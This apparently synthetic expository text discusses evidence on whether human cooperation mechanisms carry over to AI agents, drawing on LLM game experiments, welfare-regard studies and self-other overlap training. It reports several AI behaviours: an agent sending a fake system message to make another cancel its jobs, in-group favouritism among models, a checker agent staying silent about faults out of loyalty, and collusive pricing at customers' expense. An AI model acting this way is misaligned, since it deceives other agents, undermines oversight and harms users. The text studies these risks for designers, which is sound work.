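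Labels and stories affect models as they affect people. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) presented the same games to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with different stories. *Same Game, Different Story* (Gharagozlou, 2026) reanalysed those results and found that cooperation was 31 percentage points higher in a story about friends sharing than in one about business. These models are old, but *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a later test of 14 models, also found that context matters. Adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories made the models choose the option with the best total outcome 10.6 points less often. Given only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, without a story, most models defected.

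A model may defect in the bare game because it recognises the prisoner's dilemma and recalls the textbook answer. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) discusses hiding the game, for instance by offering a choice between yellow and blue. Experiments that reword a game often change several things at once. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), one prompt names the prisoner's dilemma and offers "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the moralised version omits the name and offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. If the model responds differently to the two prompts, the cause could be that it no longer recognises the game or that it follows a norm against exploitation, so a designer should change the name and the moral language separately.

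*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that in a ten-round public goods game with Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT models, cooperation often fell faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese than when they were in English. Cooperation rose with the multiplier in both languages, so the models were also responding to the payoffs.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their mathematics and planning. Li and Shirado (2025) tested how this affects cooperation in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. In a one-shot public goods game with four players, GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it worked through 15 steps. They then compared models that answer directly with reasoning models from the same companies, using 100 trials for each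 model and game.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Selfish models did well in mixed groups but badly when grouped with each other. In mixed groups that played ten rounds, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. But groups made up only of o1 averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o.

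Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern over 15 rounds. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round and could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment, while o1-mini contributed 5.4. Presenting the game as a story did not change either model's behaviour much. Llama and the other models without reasoning reached high cooperation while mostly rewarding one another, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded.

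These experiments do not show that reasoning itself causes selfishness. GPT-4o wrote its own list of reasoning steps, and in one trial the last step was to ensure self-interest, so the procedure already included a selfish goal. Models such as GPT-4o and o1 also differ in their training, not only in whether they reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides the best-controlled comparison because the same model can answer with or without extended thinking. With extended thinking, its cooperation fell by only 4 and 6 points.

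By 2026, whether a model reasoned before answering had also become a less useful guide to whether it would cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash defected both with and without reasoning. They speculate that developers now use text written by reasoning models to train even the models that answer directly. In Affonso's data, which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than whether it was a reasoning model.

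Li and Shirado compare their results to early experiments in which people gave more when hurried. Larger experiments found little or no such effect in people, so the fall in GPT-4o's cooperation is not evidence that the model shares a human mechanism.

### Regard for other models

Games with points are a narrow test, because agents increasingly work alongside other agents on real tasks. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied whether models act as if another model's welfare mattered for its own sake. It tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in seven settings.

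| Setting | Situation | What counted as regard |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A subagent's code receives hostile comments | Comforting the subagent or reporting the reviewer |
| Coworker: computing queue | Another agent can't run its jobs | Giving up places in the queue |
| Coworker: software testing | Agents share limited testing capacity | Giving up capacity |
| Coworker: procurement | Another agent needs resources | Giving it resources |
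| Peer | Another agent is stuck on a proof | Comforting it or offering help |
| Researcher | A user requests an experiment that might distress a model | Raising concerns, refusing or adding protections |
| Monitor | One agent uses harsh language towards another | Intervening |

Claude Opus 4.8 showed regard in 38% of cases on average, and the other models in 27% to 32%. The research came out of a programme run by Anthropic, which makes Claude, so replication by another group would be valuable. Results also differed greatly between settings. Grok 4.3 gave up the most places in the computing queue but never comforted a struggling peer. A single caring weight could not reproduce that pattern, and comforting a peer required much less sacrifice from a model than giving up its own work.

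Two of the models, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more regard for models from their own family. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 48% towards Claude models and 36% towards others. The partner's label mattered more than its actual identity. In the procurement setting, Opus 4.8 gave resources to a GPT-5.5 partner labelled Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, but to an Opus 4.8 partner labelled GPT-5.5 in only 15%. It rarely mentioned the partner's identity as a reason, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed the bias.

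This resembles human group bias, but a purely selfish agent can also have a reason to favour its own kind. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that believes its partner will make the same choice as itself with probability q expects 3q from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting, so it cooperates when q exceeds about 71%. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested this idea by telling nine models how similar they were to their partner, and the effect varied widely between models. Such reasoning can't explain why an agent would favour a recipient that has no matching choice to make.

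Opus 4.8 stayed on its own task when a peer's message expressed no more than moderate distress, but almost always abandoned the task to help when the distress was high or extreme. As a monitor, it could step in to stop harsh language in one conversation, but this left others unreviewed. In three of six conversations, the number left unreviewed affected its decision. In those three, it always stepped in when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. Stepping in took nothing from Opus 4.8 itself, so the experiment shows that the model weighs one recipient against others, but not how much it would sacrifice.

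Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured apparent regard and that the behaviour does not reveal its cause. A model might help because it cares, because its training in helping users carries over to other agents, because it avoids anything that resembles harm, or because it treats other agents as part of a larger self. A designer can't tell from the helping alone which of these causes will persist in a new situation. Agents that learn to exaggerate distress can also easily exploit a model that responds strongly to it. In the queue setting, a Gemini agent sent a fake system message to make a Kimi agent cancel its jobs, though agents that received such messages usually recognised the trick.

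### Warmth as a bargaining tactic

Kindness can also be a strategy. GlobeNewswire (2026) reports on a competition, run by Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues, in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. In over 180,000 negotiations, agents designed to be warm consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. An agent told to win by ruthless tactics often ended up without a deal because other agents walked away.

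One successful agent, Therapist 2.0, was instructed to build rapport above all else, but also to use everything it learned by listening to get as much value as possible from the deal. In the terms of the empathy section, it understood its partners and appeared to care about them, but its instructions gave it a λ close to 0. Its partners still benefited because it was good at reaching deals and creating value for both sides.

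The competition therefore supports designing negotiators to be warm, but it does not show that they need to care about the other side. The press release omits the size of the advantage and the models behind the agents, and people who thought to include warmth in their instructions may also have written better instructions in other respects. Other strategies also succeeded. The overall winner, NegoMate, reasoned step by step and prepared systematically before each negotiation, and another strong agent tricked opponents into revealing their private information.

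A designer can test whether a warm agent cares about the other side by seeing if it will give something up to help. After the deal is final, the agent could learn of a change that would lower its own payoff by 1 and raise the other side's by 3, when the two will never meet again. An agent that used rapport only for gain should refuse the change.

### Training a model to represent itself and others alike

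Self-other overlap fine-tuning draws more directly on the neuroscience of empathy, where some brain regions respond both to a person's own pain and to someone else's. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) applies the idea to deception. To mislead someone, a model has to treat what it would do itself differently from what it leads the other person to do. Fine-tuning the model so that its internal representations of the two become more alike should make deception harder.

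The researchers run the model on a prompt about itself and on a matching prompt about someone else, and record the internal activity each time. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

D(A_self, A_other)

where the two As are the recorded activities and D measures how different they are. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, (2, 1) for the self prompt and (0, 1) for the other. The average squared difference is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. If training moves them to (1.2, 1) and (0.8, 1), it falls to 0.08. Nothing in this objective rewards honest answers, so any increase in honesty has to be a side effect of the overlap.

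The team trained three language models five times each and tested every trained version on 250 examples adapted from an existing test of deception. Deceptive answers became much less common. All the training runs together took only about 65 minutes.

One objection is that a good agent needs to distinguish itself from others, because a partner may hold a false belief or want something different. Too much overlap could lead the agent to assume that the partner shares its wishes, like the apple-eating agent that would pity a partner living on pears. A second objection is that overlap does not amount to concern for others. A model could become honest in the test because it no longer separates two similar sentences, without giving any more weight to the other person's interests. A capable model might also learn to keep the distinction in a form that D does not measure.

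Some of these objections are easy to test. The designer can ask the trained model what someone with outdated information will believe, to check that it can still predict other people's beliefs. A control version could receive the same amount of training on prompt pairs unrelated to self and other. If its deception falls just as much, the overlap was not the cause. Since honesty is only one part of cooperation, the model should also play social dilemmas before and after training.

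### Telling a pattern from a disposition

A model may cooperate because it has something like a stable caring weight, or because the prompt contains a friendly word, and such words usually precede friendly behaviour in human writing. Both can produce the same behaviour in an ordinary game, so the designer has to vary the wording and the payoffs separately to tell them apart. The table compares an agent with a λ of 0.5 to one that only follows the word "cooperate". In the three prisoner's dilemmas, the partner is certain to cooperate.

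| Test | Stable λ of 0.5 | Follows the word "cooperate" |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with the usual names | Helps | Helps |
| The same game with options called "yellow" and "blue" | Helps | Unpredictable |
| The names swapped, so that "cooperate" is the selfish option | Helps | Takes the selfish option |
| A new choice in which "cooperating" costs 4 and brings the partner only 1 | Refuses | Helps |

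The designer should run each version many times and vary details that should not matter, such as the order of the options. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites a study in which four frontier models changed their moral judgement in 0% to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order.

The designer should also test the agent outside games, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about games and may pass these tests for that reason. The test should be work that resembles the agent's future job, in which helping means giving something up and cooperation is not mentioned. If the agent shares points in games but never shares computing time in this work, its behaviour in games was a poor guide to how it behaves in realistic work.

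Designers do not always want stable behaviour. GPT-5 Nano's refusal to cooperate, for example, is very stable across partners. An agent meant to simulate people should change its choices when the label changes, about as much as people do. But a negotiator is unreliable if it treats a customer differently because the prompt says "business".

The designer has little reason to add a borrowed mechanism if the model's cooperation is adequate and continues under these changes. Otherwise, the designer can first try a plain description of the agent's role. In the software-testing setting, Opus 4.8 nearly always gave up capacity when its instructions made it responsible for all the agents' outcomes, and almost never did when they made it responsible only for its own service. A borrowed mechanism should have to outperform such an instruction in situations the designer did not use to tune either one.

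## Judging whether a human mechanism will carry over

A mechanism that works in people can fail in a machine if it relies on conditions that only people meet. Concern for reputation, for example, does little to restrain an agent that can start again under a new name. A designer who wants to borrow a mechanism therefore needs to know why it works in people and whether the same reasons apply to the agent.

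### The case for copying human social drives

Cameron Berg argued in 2022 that AI researchers should copy some of the brain mechanisms behind social behaviour. Many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe rely on a human judge. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue about a question and a person decides which one won. Berg argued that the reason to trust such a judge is that most human brains run what he called prosocial algorithms, which lead people to consider others' interests, notice suspicious behaviour and doubt their own judgement. He proposed that researchers identify these algorithms using the mathematical models of cognitive neuroscience, then build refined versions into AI systems that learn by reinforcement.

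People are also jealous, short-sighted and overconfident, so they may seem a poor model to copy. Berg replied that designers could leave out drives such as envy, but he admitted that some good drives may come with bad ones. An agent that can love its neighbour may also be able to hate anyone who harms them. He put more weight on a second reply, that people can criticise their own values and that this ability is worth copying.

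Berg also argued that greater intelligence should not spoil an agent's social motives, because intelligence and prosocial behaviour are hardly related among people. This is weak evidence about machines, since AI might cover a much wider range of intelligence than people do. His plan also depends on the quality of the findings it uses. For example, a designer who had copied a "restraint circuit" from the early stimulation experiments would have been relying on a guess.

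Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI at Astera, has tried to specify the machinery. He starts from a puzzle. The brain learns its concepts from experience, so genes can't specify in advance which pattern of activity will mean "my friend is in pain". Yet that thought reliably produces compassion. Byrnes proposes roughly the following steps:

1. Innate detectors respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a way of walking or the sound of speech.
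2. The brain learns which of its own thoughts accompany these signals, so that merely thinking of a friend comes to trigger the same response.
3. Imagining the friend's feelings briefly evokes a trace of those feelings.
4. An innate circuit combines the two signals and produces pleasure or displeasure.

Byrnes uses the term Sympathy Reward for the reward a person gets from imagining that a friend feels good. When the person imagines that the friend feels good about them, he calls it Approval Reward, which he thinks also grows into pride and respect for norms. The same circuit can produce spite towards an enemy, though a designer could lock it in the "friend" setting. This is still a hypothesis about the brain, so it belongs in grade D. It is useful to a designer because it shows that an agent would need a way to recognise people, an estimate of what they feel, and a link from that estimate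 to the agent's reward.

In 2026 Byrnes assessed how far these two rewards would help in designing AI. He concluded that neither is safe alone. An agent with only Sympathy Reward might drug people into permanent bliss, and an agent that only sought approval would flatter them. A simple formula shows how the two might balance:

reward = change in the person's feelings + b × change in their approval of the agent

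The effects in this table are invented.

| Action | Feelings | Approval | Reward if b = 0.2 | Reward if b = 0.6 | Reward if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a useful but unwelcome warning | +4 | −3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Flatter the person | 0 | +2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Drug the person against their will | +6 | −8 | 4.4 | 1.2 | −2 |

The agent gives the warning only if b is between 0.4 and 0.8. Byrnes argues that some intermediate balance should avoid both extremes, but he acknowledges that nobody knows where it is. Such a balance may not exist for a formula this simple. If the drug improved the person's feelings by 10 instead of 6, no value of b would make the warning the best choice.

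Byrnes therefore hopes for an agent that takes pride in finding out the truth and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it. He would rather build this pride on a dislike of being confused than on the approval of particular people, because an agent can probably learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. He expects even this plan to fail, and prefers it only because the alternatives seem worse to him. The plan is for a future kind of AI that learns the way the human cortex does, so it doesn't apply directly to agents built on today's language models.

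### Power and the chance of being caught

People usually deal with others who are about as powerful as they are and can punish them or warn friends about them. If human restraint depends on this, it may disappear in an agent that nobody can catch or punish.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much can depend on detection. Suppose a selfish agent plays for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after each round there is a 90% chance of another. Its partner cooperates until it notices a defection and then defects forever. An agent that always cooperates earns an average of 3 / 0.1 = 30 in total. If the partner notices each defection with probability q, an agent that always defects earns

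(5 + 9q) / (0.1 + 0.9q)

An agent that defects can expect to earn 14 in total if its partner notices every defection. If the chance of the partner noticing each defection, q, is below one ninth, the agent can expect more than 30, the total it would earn by cooperating. If the agent is strong enough to go on earning 3 per round after its partner stops cooperating, defecting earns more than cooperating at every value of q.

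But some human restraint doesn't depend on the risk of being caught. People cooperate in anonymous games they play only once, and an agent with a caring weight λ greater than 0.4 would cooperate with a cooperative partner in the game above even if q were zero. Byrnes makes a similar point about honesty. He says he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is comfortable disagreeing with people in public when he is sure he is right. He takes this as a sign that he cares more about being an honest person than about avoiding disapproval.

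This reply shows that such motives are possible, not that they would survive a large change in power. The players in anonymous games grew up among people who could punish them, and they usually play for a few dollars. Byrnes himself thinks these motives can withstand extreme inequality of power only if the designer sets them up correctly. Researchers could study this in simulation by training agents among equals, then giving one agent far more computing power or resources than its partners. If that agent stops cooperating, its restraint depended on the balance of power.

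### Agents without a body or a childhood

Human social drives develop in a body, over many years of caring for others, being cared for and being judged. An artificial agent has none of this history, so the same innate circuit could lead to different behaviour. In Byrnes's account, people learn the targets of these drives through faces, voices and touch. If the agent learned the wrong targets, it might be indifferent to people or spend resources caring for teddy bears.

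Berg replies that the basic drives come first and experience only refines them, since young children and even chimpanzees help others without long training. Designers could also make up for some of the human equipment a machine lacks, for example with software that detects human speech. But in the Milan experiment, children who had time to think became more prosocial with age. A designer who copied only the impulses of a three-year-old would miss whatever caused that change.

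Developers can also copy an agent exactly, which changes how its failures are distributed. Suppose that each of 1,000 people has an independent 1% chance of a serious moral failing. About ten will have it, and the rest can expose or restrain them. If a design has a 1% chance of the same failing and a company runs 1,000 copies of it, there is a 99% chance that none has it and a 1% chance that all do. Human institutions that rely on honest colleagues to report dishonest ones may then be useless.

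Copying also has an advantage, because developers who find a fault in one copy can repair it in all of them. Testers can present the same agent with thousands of variations of a situation, which they can't do with a person. But testing only covers the situations testers think of, and every copy shares any fault the tests miss.

### Does the design need the brain at all?

General methods have often beaten designs based on human thinking. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued this in 2019, citing examples such as chess and Go, where programs that relied on search and learning overtook those built around human knowledge of the game. A designer who spends a year building an artificial empathy circuit may find that a larger model given a plain instruction cooperates just as well.

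*The Rhetoric and Reality of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that people vastly overstate the similarity between neural networks and human cognition, even though the brain inspired neural networks, the most successful general method. The paper finds subtler parallels with human reasoning in three ordinary statistical methods. One of them, bagging, could be invented without studying neurons. It averages the answers of many models trained on different random samples of the data, somewhat as a group might pool its members' opinions.

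A better answer is that a general learning method still needs an objective. The independent learners in Clean Up failed because each was trained to maximise only its own reward. Human cooperation can suggest what to add to the objective, such as a weight on others' rewards, and the algorithm can then learn how to achieve it. This requires much less biology than copying a circuit. Some alternatives require none, such as the agreements on payments that made language models cooperate.

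### What brain words hide

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to non-human things. It is common among users of AI, but Salles, Evers and Farisco (2020), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, examine it among AI researchers, particularly those who take inspiration from the brain. The Ethics Blog (2020), published by their research centre, summarises their argument. Brain-inspired research describes machines in both psychological terms, such as "learning", and neuroscientific ones, such as "neuron" and "synapse". These terms make a machine sound as if it already worked like a brain, which encourages hype and hides how the technology differs from human intelligence. They can also lead researchers to treat the brain as the privileged source of ideas for AI, and neuroscientists to accept AI too readily as a model of the brain.

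Salles and colleagues don't object to cooperation between the two fields, and a borrowed word does little harm if everyone knows what it refers to. "Caring weight", for example, is a human term for a number in a formula. Borrowed words mislead when they suggest more than the designer has built. Calling a component an "empathy module" implies that it recognises distress, responds to it and works with unfamiliar people. A description such as "adds 0.3 times the partner's estimated reward to the agent's own" implies none of this and makes clear what to test. Designers can test their own claims by replacing every psychological or neural term with a description of what the code does. If a claim no longer seems interesting, most of its appeal came from the vocabulary.

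Human-like features also affect the people who use the agent. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reports that such features make machines seem warmer and more competent and can make people more willing to cooperate with them. The same features can also lead people to overestimate what a machine understands and to rely on it when they shouldn't. A designer who gives an agent a name and a friendly voice to encourage cooperation should therefore also check whether users still notice its mistakes.

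### People treat machines differently

A human mechanism may fail in a machine even if the designer copies it perfectly, because the machine's partners may not treat it as they would treat a person. Yasseri and colleagues describe a "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. They report a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment from 2019 in which participants played with a person or a bot and received true or false information about which it was. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot.

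Distrust only partly explains why people cooperate less with machines. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites work by Karpus and colleagues from 2021, in which people expected an artificial partner to cooperate as much as a human would, but still cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. The worked model can represent this difference as a lower λ towards machines. If a player is sure that the partner will cooperate, cooperating requires a λ of at least 0.4. A player with a λ of 0.5 towards people and 0.3 towards machines will therefore cooperate with a person and exploit a machine, even when equally sure that both will cooperate.

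This may be reasonable if nobody loses anything when the machine earns less. But when an agent negotiates for a customer or shares resources on a team's behalf, a person bears its losses. An agent that relies on its partner's sense of obligation will then serve that person badly. Caring agents in simulations also did badly when they met selfish partners.

How much less people cooperate with artificial partners varies between experiments. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), participants cooperated in 52% of choices with human partners and 49% with artificial ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.138). Participants also reported what they expected their partner to do, which made it possible to distinguish exploitation (defecting while expecting cooperation) from defection by people who expected their partner to defect. This distinction matters to designers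 because reassuring people that an agent is cooperative might reduce the second kind of defection but could encourage exploitation. Culture may also matter, since participants in Japan have cooperated equally with people and artificial agents, while participants in the United States have not.

A partner's behaviour can also matter more than whether it is labelled human or artificial. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised profit, and found that cooperation depended on the opponent's type and strategy. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, put three people and a bot in a repeated public goods game and labelled the bot either human or artificial. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the bot's label did not.

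Conversation seems to help a great deal. In a laboratory experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, 234 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

| Partner and communication | Cooperation by participants |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, chat before the first round of each game | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |
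| Human, chat before every round | About 8 points lower than with the AI |

With chat, people cooperated at least as much with the AI as with another person. The 8-point difference was borderline statistically significant and was no longer reliable in the last three games. Because no group played with a human partner without chat, the experiment can't show whether people without chat would have cooperated less with the AI than with a person, a penalty that conversation could then remove.

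Similar rates of cooperation can also come from different strategies. When people could chat before every round, the most common strategy with a human partner was tit-for-tat, at 40%, but nobody seemed to use it with the AI. With the AI, 40% appeared to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15% with a human. These estimates are uncertain, because a player who reciprocates and one who always cooperates behave identically until their partner defects. The AI rarely defected first, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always been the first to defect.

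A designer can't assume that reciprocity will work the same way with a less cooperative AI. GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating and did what it said it would, which may be why one conversation was enough. Where conversation isn't possible, rewards and punishments are another option. Yasseri and colleagues report experiments in which these reduced people's bias against partners they believed to be machines.

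### Leaving cooperation to the machines

People might also let their agents cooperate while they defect themselves. Hintze and Adami explored this in a simulation with no human participants (*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, 2024). In the simulation, 1,024 players played a public goods game in groups of five, and AI agents replaced some of each player's four neighbours. Each player had a probability of cooperating, and players that earned more left more descendants.

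In this game, a player who gives 1 unit gets back r/5, where r is the multiplier. With r = 3, the player gets back 0.6 and so loses 0.4. Hintze and Adami compared three policies for the agents. When the agents always had to cooperate, the pot grew, but each player still lost 0.4 by giving, and the players did not become more cooperative. When players could set the behaviour of the agents around them, they evolved to defect while making the agents cooperate. These players did well because they received 0.6 from each cooperating agent without giving anything.

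Only the third policy, in which agents copied the player, made the players more cooperative. If two of the four neighbours are such agents, a player who gives 1 unit causes three contributions and gets back 3 × 3/5 = 1.8. In general, giving pays if

r ≥ (k + 1) / (ρk + 1)

where k is the number of neighbours and ρ is the share of them that copy the player. With four neighbours, the multiplier has to be at least 5 without any agents, but only 1.67 if half of the neighbours are agents. This is conditional cooperation in a simple form, and it works by changing what the player earns. Agents that cooperate whatever the player does give the player no such reason.

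The result depends on the agents paying for their own contributions, as they do in the model. If the player owned the two agents and had to pay for them, giving would cost 3 units and return only 1.8, so the player would face the dilemma again. The result also depends on the agents copying the player perfectly. If each did the opposite of what the player did 20% of the time, the multiplier would have to be at least 2.27, instead of 1.67, for giving to benefit the player.

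The model rewarded only earnings, so the simulated players' selfishness doesn't show that people would exploit their agents in the same way. Michigan State University's press release about the study, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, nevertheless describes AI agents that "override natural human greed". The evidence on real people is mixed. According to Yasseri and colleagues, handing decisions to an artificial agent encourages prosocial behaviour under some conditions, but it can also make dishonesty easier, because a machine may carry out instructions that a human assistant would refuse.

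### Cooperation against the people the agents serve

More cooperation usually looks like an improvement in a two-player game, but only because nobody outside the game has a payoff. Suppose two sellers let agents set their prices, with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as before. Each seller gets 3 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If one undercuts the other, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. "Cooperating" here means fixing prices at the customers' expense.

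A caring weight makes the problem worse if it covers only the other seller. If λ = 0.5 and the other seller charges the high price, matching it is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 and undercutting is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the agent colludes. If the weight also covers customers, who lose 6 when both prices are high and nothing when one is low, colluding is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (3 − 6) = 0. Undercutting is still worth 2.5, so the agent undercuts. The designer has to decide whose payoffs count before deciding how much the agent should care.

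Agents may also learn to cooperate in this way without a social drive copied from humans. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared people with reinforcement learning algorithms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Anwar and Georgalos, the same economic conditions influenced cooperation in both, but the algorithms cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky. The algorithms also sustained cooperation with strategies that people rarely use, so an inspector who looks only for human patterns of collusion could miss collusion between algorithms.

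Loyalty among agents can damage oversight too. Suppose an agent that checks another agent's work earns 1 for reporting a fault, and the other agent loses 4. If the checker gives weight λ to the other agent's payoff and 1 − λ to its own, reporting is worth (1 − λ) − 4λ = 1 − 5λ, so it stays silent when λ is above 0.2. The concern for others that makes an agent helpful to its colleagues can therefore make it a poor inspector, unless it also counts the harm that the fault does to users. This is worth testing because some language models appear to show regard for other models, especially those of their own family.

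Hintze and Adami give a milder example. A maker of self-driving cars could program them to let other cars merge, which would help everyone. It could also make them especially polite to cars of the same brand, to advertise the brand. The company could then report that its cars cooperate more than ever, while other drivers wait longer. A measure of cooperation should therefore include people outside the group as well as the agents in it.

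### A transfer checklist

Before building a human mechanism into an agent, the designer can answer five questions to check whether it is likely to carry over. The example in the table is an agent that shares computing time with agents from other teams. Its designer wants to borrow conditional cooperation by raising the agent's caring weight when a partner has been helpful.

| Question | Answer for the example |
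|---|---|
| What function is the designer borrowing? | Sharing with partners that share, without being exploited by those that don't |
| Which conditions does it rely on in people? | People recognise one another, meet again, remember fairly accurately who helped and can withhold help from those who didn't |
| Which of these hold for the agent? | Agents meet often and keep accurate logs, but a team can restart its agent under a new name |
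| What is the plain baseline without the biology? | Equal quotas, combined with an instruction to give up time that the agent doesn't need |
| Which result would make the designer drop the mechanism? | It fails to reduce late jobs by at least 10% compared with the baseline, or users outside the arrangement wait longer |

The first answer should describe what the mechanism does, without words such as "empathy" or "trust", so that the designer can compare it with alternatives that do the same job. The second draws on the evidence about people, so the grade of that evidence matters. If nobody knows why a mechanism works in people, as with oxytocin's effect on low-trusting men, the designer can't list the conditions it depends on and has no basis for expecting it to transfer.

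A missing condition doesn't always rule the mechanism out. In the example, the company could give each team a permanent identity that its agents can't change. If this isn't possible, the designer should simulate the failure by letting some agents exploit their partners, change their names and start again. The designer should also test the agent with exact copies of itself and, if it will work with people, with people who know it is artificial.

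The designer should tune the baseline as much as the borrowed mechanism. Before seeing any data, the designer should write down what result would count as failure, because a mechanism with an appealing biological story is easy to excuse afterwards. The 10% in the table is only an example. The right figure depends on how much the mechanism costs to build and maintain and how much harm it could do if it failed.
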